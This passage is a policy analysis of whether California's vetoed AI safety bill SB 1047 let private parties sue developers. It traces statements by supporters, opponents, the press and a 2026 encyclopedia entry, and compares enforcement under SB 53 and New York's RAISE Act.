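The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was one of the few people to raise the subject, and he denied the claim. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, probably written in early June 2024, he listed things the bill did not do. He wrote that it "doesn't call for a private right of action", which he explained as letting individual citizens sue AI companies "for a wide set of reasons". He added that the attorney general could sue in extreme circumstances.

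Marcus does not seem to have been answering someone who had claimed the opposite. The rest of his list includes a ban on training large models and an approval process like the one for new drugs, and his point was that the bill was weaker than he wanted. He also quoted two critics at length in the same post, but none of the passages he quoted is about private suits.

Wiener made the other clear denial in his July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, where he wrote that only the Attorney General could sue under the bill. The campaign for the bill described enforcement the same way. Its web page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* mentions the Attorney General's power to act against a developer whose irresponsible behavior caused severe harm or whose negligence threatened public safety.

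Some readers had trouble with the damages clause for a different reason. In one online discussion, a reader quoted the clause, and another participant replied that it covered only violations of the bill's own rules, for which the Attorney General could sue. The two then argued about whether a developer could be liable if its model caused much less than $500 million in damage. Neither suggested that a victim could bring the case. On the amount of harm, the reader who had quoted the clause was closer to the truth, since a violation that injured one person could have been enough for the largest penalties.

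### What the opponents objected to

Opponents would have had good reason to complain if they had found a private right of action in the bill. Some people object strongly to such rights. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, Goldberg and Hansen (2025) call these suits "vigilante actions" and argue that lawyers use them to make money from technical violations that hurt nobody, because settling is often cheaper for companies than fighting.

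One of their examples is a federal law that lets a consumer recover up to $1,500 for each unwanted call or text. They count 2,788 cases under that law in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. In their introduction, they mention SB 1047 as a bill that Newsom vetoed to allow more time, and they don't suggest that it contained the kind of right they were warning about.

The California Chamber of Commerce led a large business coalition against SB 1047. In a letter of March 26, 2024, CalChamber (2024) objected to the penalties, the perjury rule, the possible deletion of models, and developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. It did not mention private suits. This is fairly strong evidence that the coalition did not read the bill as allowing them, because the March draft contained the two phrases most likely to suggest them, "persons aggrieved" and "actions brought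 by individuals injured". The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, also signed the letter and would have been looking for any new right to sue.

The coalition's language about liability became stronger later. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to the Assembly in August, compared AI developers to engine makers who are "automatically liable" when somebody else builds a dangerous car. On September 6, CalChamber (2024) asked Newsom to veto the bill, complaining of "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability". This was misleading, since the final text required developers to take reasonable care and did not make them pay for every harm. The coalition did not say in either document who would sue, so readers could easily have imagined that victims would.

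Other opponents were similarly vague. In April, the tech industry group Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to imagine every possible misuse "under threat of subsequent legal action". A year later, CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) described the bill as exposing developers to "significant liability".

Kyla Christoffersen Powell, the head of the Civil Justice Association, came closest to making the claim. Powell (2024) published an op-ed in Capitol Weekly on August 16 under a headline in which "safe & secure" really meant "see you in court". She warned that AI would become "the next frontier in litigation" and complained that the bill offered jury instructions to help lawyers prepare cases against developers. But she also wrote that the bill let the Attorney General take civil action, and she named no other plaintiff.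 The day before the op-ed appeared, Wiener had announced that he would abolish the office responsible for the jury instructions.

Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher and entrepreneur, was worried about juries too. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he imagined a developer that releases a model with safeguards it believes are reasonable. Years later, when views on AI have changed, "some aggressive prosecutor" persuades a jury that they were not. Ng mixed up criminal and civil law here. The only new crime in the bill was perjury, and the Attorney General would have had to bring a civil case over poor safeguards. His worry about hindsight still makes sense for a civil case. Whether the case is criminal or civil, the person bringing it in his example works for the government.

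Y Combinator's best-known claim was that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". It appeared in a letter from startup founders that Y Combinator organized. Wiener called this "categorically false", since perjury requires a deliberate lie. The claim was wrong, but it differed from the claim that private people could sue, because a private plaintiff cannot send anyone to jail.

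Andreessen Horowitz exaggerated the state's power under the bill. In its August letter, the firm wrote that the Attorney General could "impose massive penalties" and that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General ordered its developer to shut it down. The Attorney General would have had to ask a court to impose penalties or order a shutdown.

Two lists of false statements about the bill support the view that the claim was not in wide circulation. Brookings published one two days before the veto and named four major misrepresentations:

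- developers would have to guarantee that their models were safe;
- they could go to prison for honest mistakes;
- the shutdown requirement would apply to open models that developers no longer controlled;
- the bill applied directly to startups, small businesses and academics.

*Lies and deception*, an article about Andreessen Horowitz's campaign co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, discusses many of the same claims. It also criticizes members of Congress for writing that the bill required companies to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. Neither list mentions a private right to sue. Both came from writers who wanted to correct false claims made against the bill, and a false claim that anyone could sue would have been easy to correct.

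### Press reports and the veto message

News reports probably did more than the opposition letters to mislead people. After the veto, Engadget reported in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* that companies "could be sued if their model caused critical harm", without saying who could sue. The previous sentence said that amendments had removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligence when no catastrophe had occurred, so a reader could conclude that the Attorney General would have little role and someone else would sue. Engadget also described the penalties as a "minimum" of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill set no minimum, and those were roughly the maximum penalties for a model at the $100 million cost threshold.

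Roll Call (2024) wrote that the bill "would have placed the liability for catastrophic harms on developers". That is defensible, since a developer could have owed the state penalties and damages. But most people take liability for harm to mean that the injured person can sue, and the phrase does not rule that out.

Other reporters avoided the problem by specifying who could sue. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) said the California attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also said the attorney general could hold developers liable, and CFO Dive reported that the bill authorized the attorney general to bring civil actions.

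Several reports correctly named the Attorney General as the plaintiff but were wrong or unclear about when the office could sue. Fortune (2024) accurately reported on August 26 that Anthropic had objected to an earlier version because it let the Attorney General sue for negligence even if no disaster had occurred. But KQED wrote that Wiener had removed this power, and Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only if critical harm had occurred or was imminent. In fact, the amendments limited the largest penalties, but the Attorney General could still have sued over a violation that had hurt nobody.

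The vague wording about liability continued in 2025, when writers compared SB 1047 with its successor, SB 53. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* said that SB 1047 "would have held large AI companies liable for catastrophic harms". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* drew the same contrast and quoted Wiener, who had ended a message about SB 53 with "No liability". Someone who remembers only that SB 1047 had liability and SB 53 did not could easily conclude that SB 1047 would have let victims sue.

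The veto message does not support the claim. Newsom (2024) did not mention lawsuits, liability or the Attorney General. He mainly objected to sorting models by size and cost, which had nothing to do with who could sue. The closest he came to the subject was writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but he did not specify who should enforce them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted Newsom's explanation for the veto. He thought Newsom was wrong to prefer rules on particular uses of AI, and dismissed as nonsense the argument that the bill fell short because it left out smaller models. He suggested that the real reasons were concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. Lobbyists may have raised fears of liability with Newsom, but that would not show that the bill let private people sue.

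### The claim in 2026

The You On AI Field Guide, an online encyclopedia with more than 8,500 entries, makes the claim. Its entry on SB 1047, which was online in June 2026, describes the bill as including "a narrow private right of action for catastrophic harms". According to the entry, industry opposition came to focus on this provision, and supporters defended it as narrower than comparable rules in product liability law.

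All three statements appear to be wrong. The final text has no such provision, and the opponents' letters focused on other issues, such as perjury, penalties, shutdown requirements and open models. Marcus and Wiener, who supported the bill, had no reason to defend the provision as narrow, because both said it did not exist.

The entry lists the bill and the veto message as further reading but cites no section for the private right of action. It also names AB 2013, a law about disclosing training data, as the weaker successor to SB 1047. Newsom signed AB 2013 the day before he vetoed SB 1047, so it cannot have been a response to the veto. Because the entry makes two basic errors about the legislation, the Field Guide is useful only as an example of the mistaken claim about lawsuits.

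The source of the error is unclear. The writer may have seen an early draft or misunderstood the whistleblower provision, which did create a narrow right to go to court. Or the writer may have confused SB 1047 with SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026 and does let injured users sue. Lawyers noticed that right immediately, and National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) put "Opens the Door to Private Lawsuits" in its headline.

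Even the Field Guide did not say that anyone could sue. A right limited to catastrophic harms would have excluded nearly everybody, including a person in another city who was angry about a skipped safety protocol. No second clear example of the claim from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though it could easily exist in hard-to-search places such as podcasts and private newsletters.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

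SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026, leaves much less room for this misunderstanding. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, a civil penalty must be recovered in an action "brought only by the Attorney General", whereas SB 1047 did not have the word "only".

SB 53 penalizes large developers that fail to publish or send required documents, make prohibited statements about their risks or safety measures, fail to report an incident, or do not follow their own safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. For the developer that spent $200 million on computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first dangerous violation. But SB 53 does not require harm or an imminent risk of it, so a developer could be penalized just for failing to publish its framework,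 which would not have triggered SB 1047's 10 percent penalty.

The word "only" applies to the civil penalty. A customer who sues under a consumer protection law is asking for something else, such as a refund or an injunction, so this clause alone probably would not get the case dismissed. The consumer suits that Lily Li predicted in her comments to the IAPP are therefore still possible. Li mentioned penalties by the Attorney General when she discussed the older bill.

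Whistleblowers are the exception under SB 53, as they were under SB 1047. Latham & Watkins describes SB 53 as giving them a private right of action with fee-shifting, so an employer that loses may have to pay the employee's legal costs. That makes it easier for a fired engineer to find a lawyer. SB 1047's provision for employees did not mention legal fees. Under both, the employee sues over how the company treated her, so a member of the public injured by the model could not use the right.

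New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on the most advanced models, also leaves enforcement to the state. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says that the New York attorney general enforces the act and that it creates no private right of action. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

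JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* agrees that third parties have no general right to sue, but says the act lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. Workers may not need that provision, because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the attorney general could originally have sought up to $10 million for a first violation of the act and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these maximums to $1 million and $3 million before the law was final. The original amounts matched SB 1047's maximum penalties for a model that cost $100 million in computing power.
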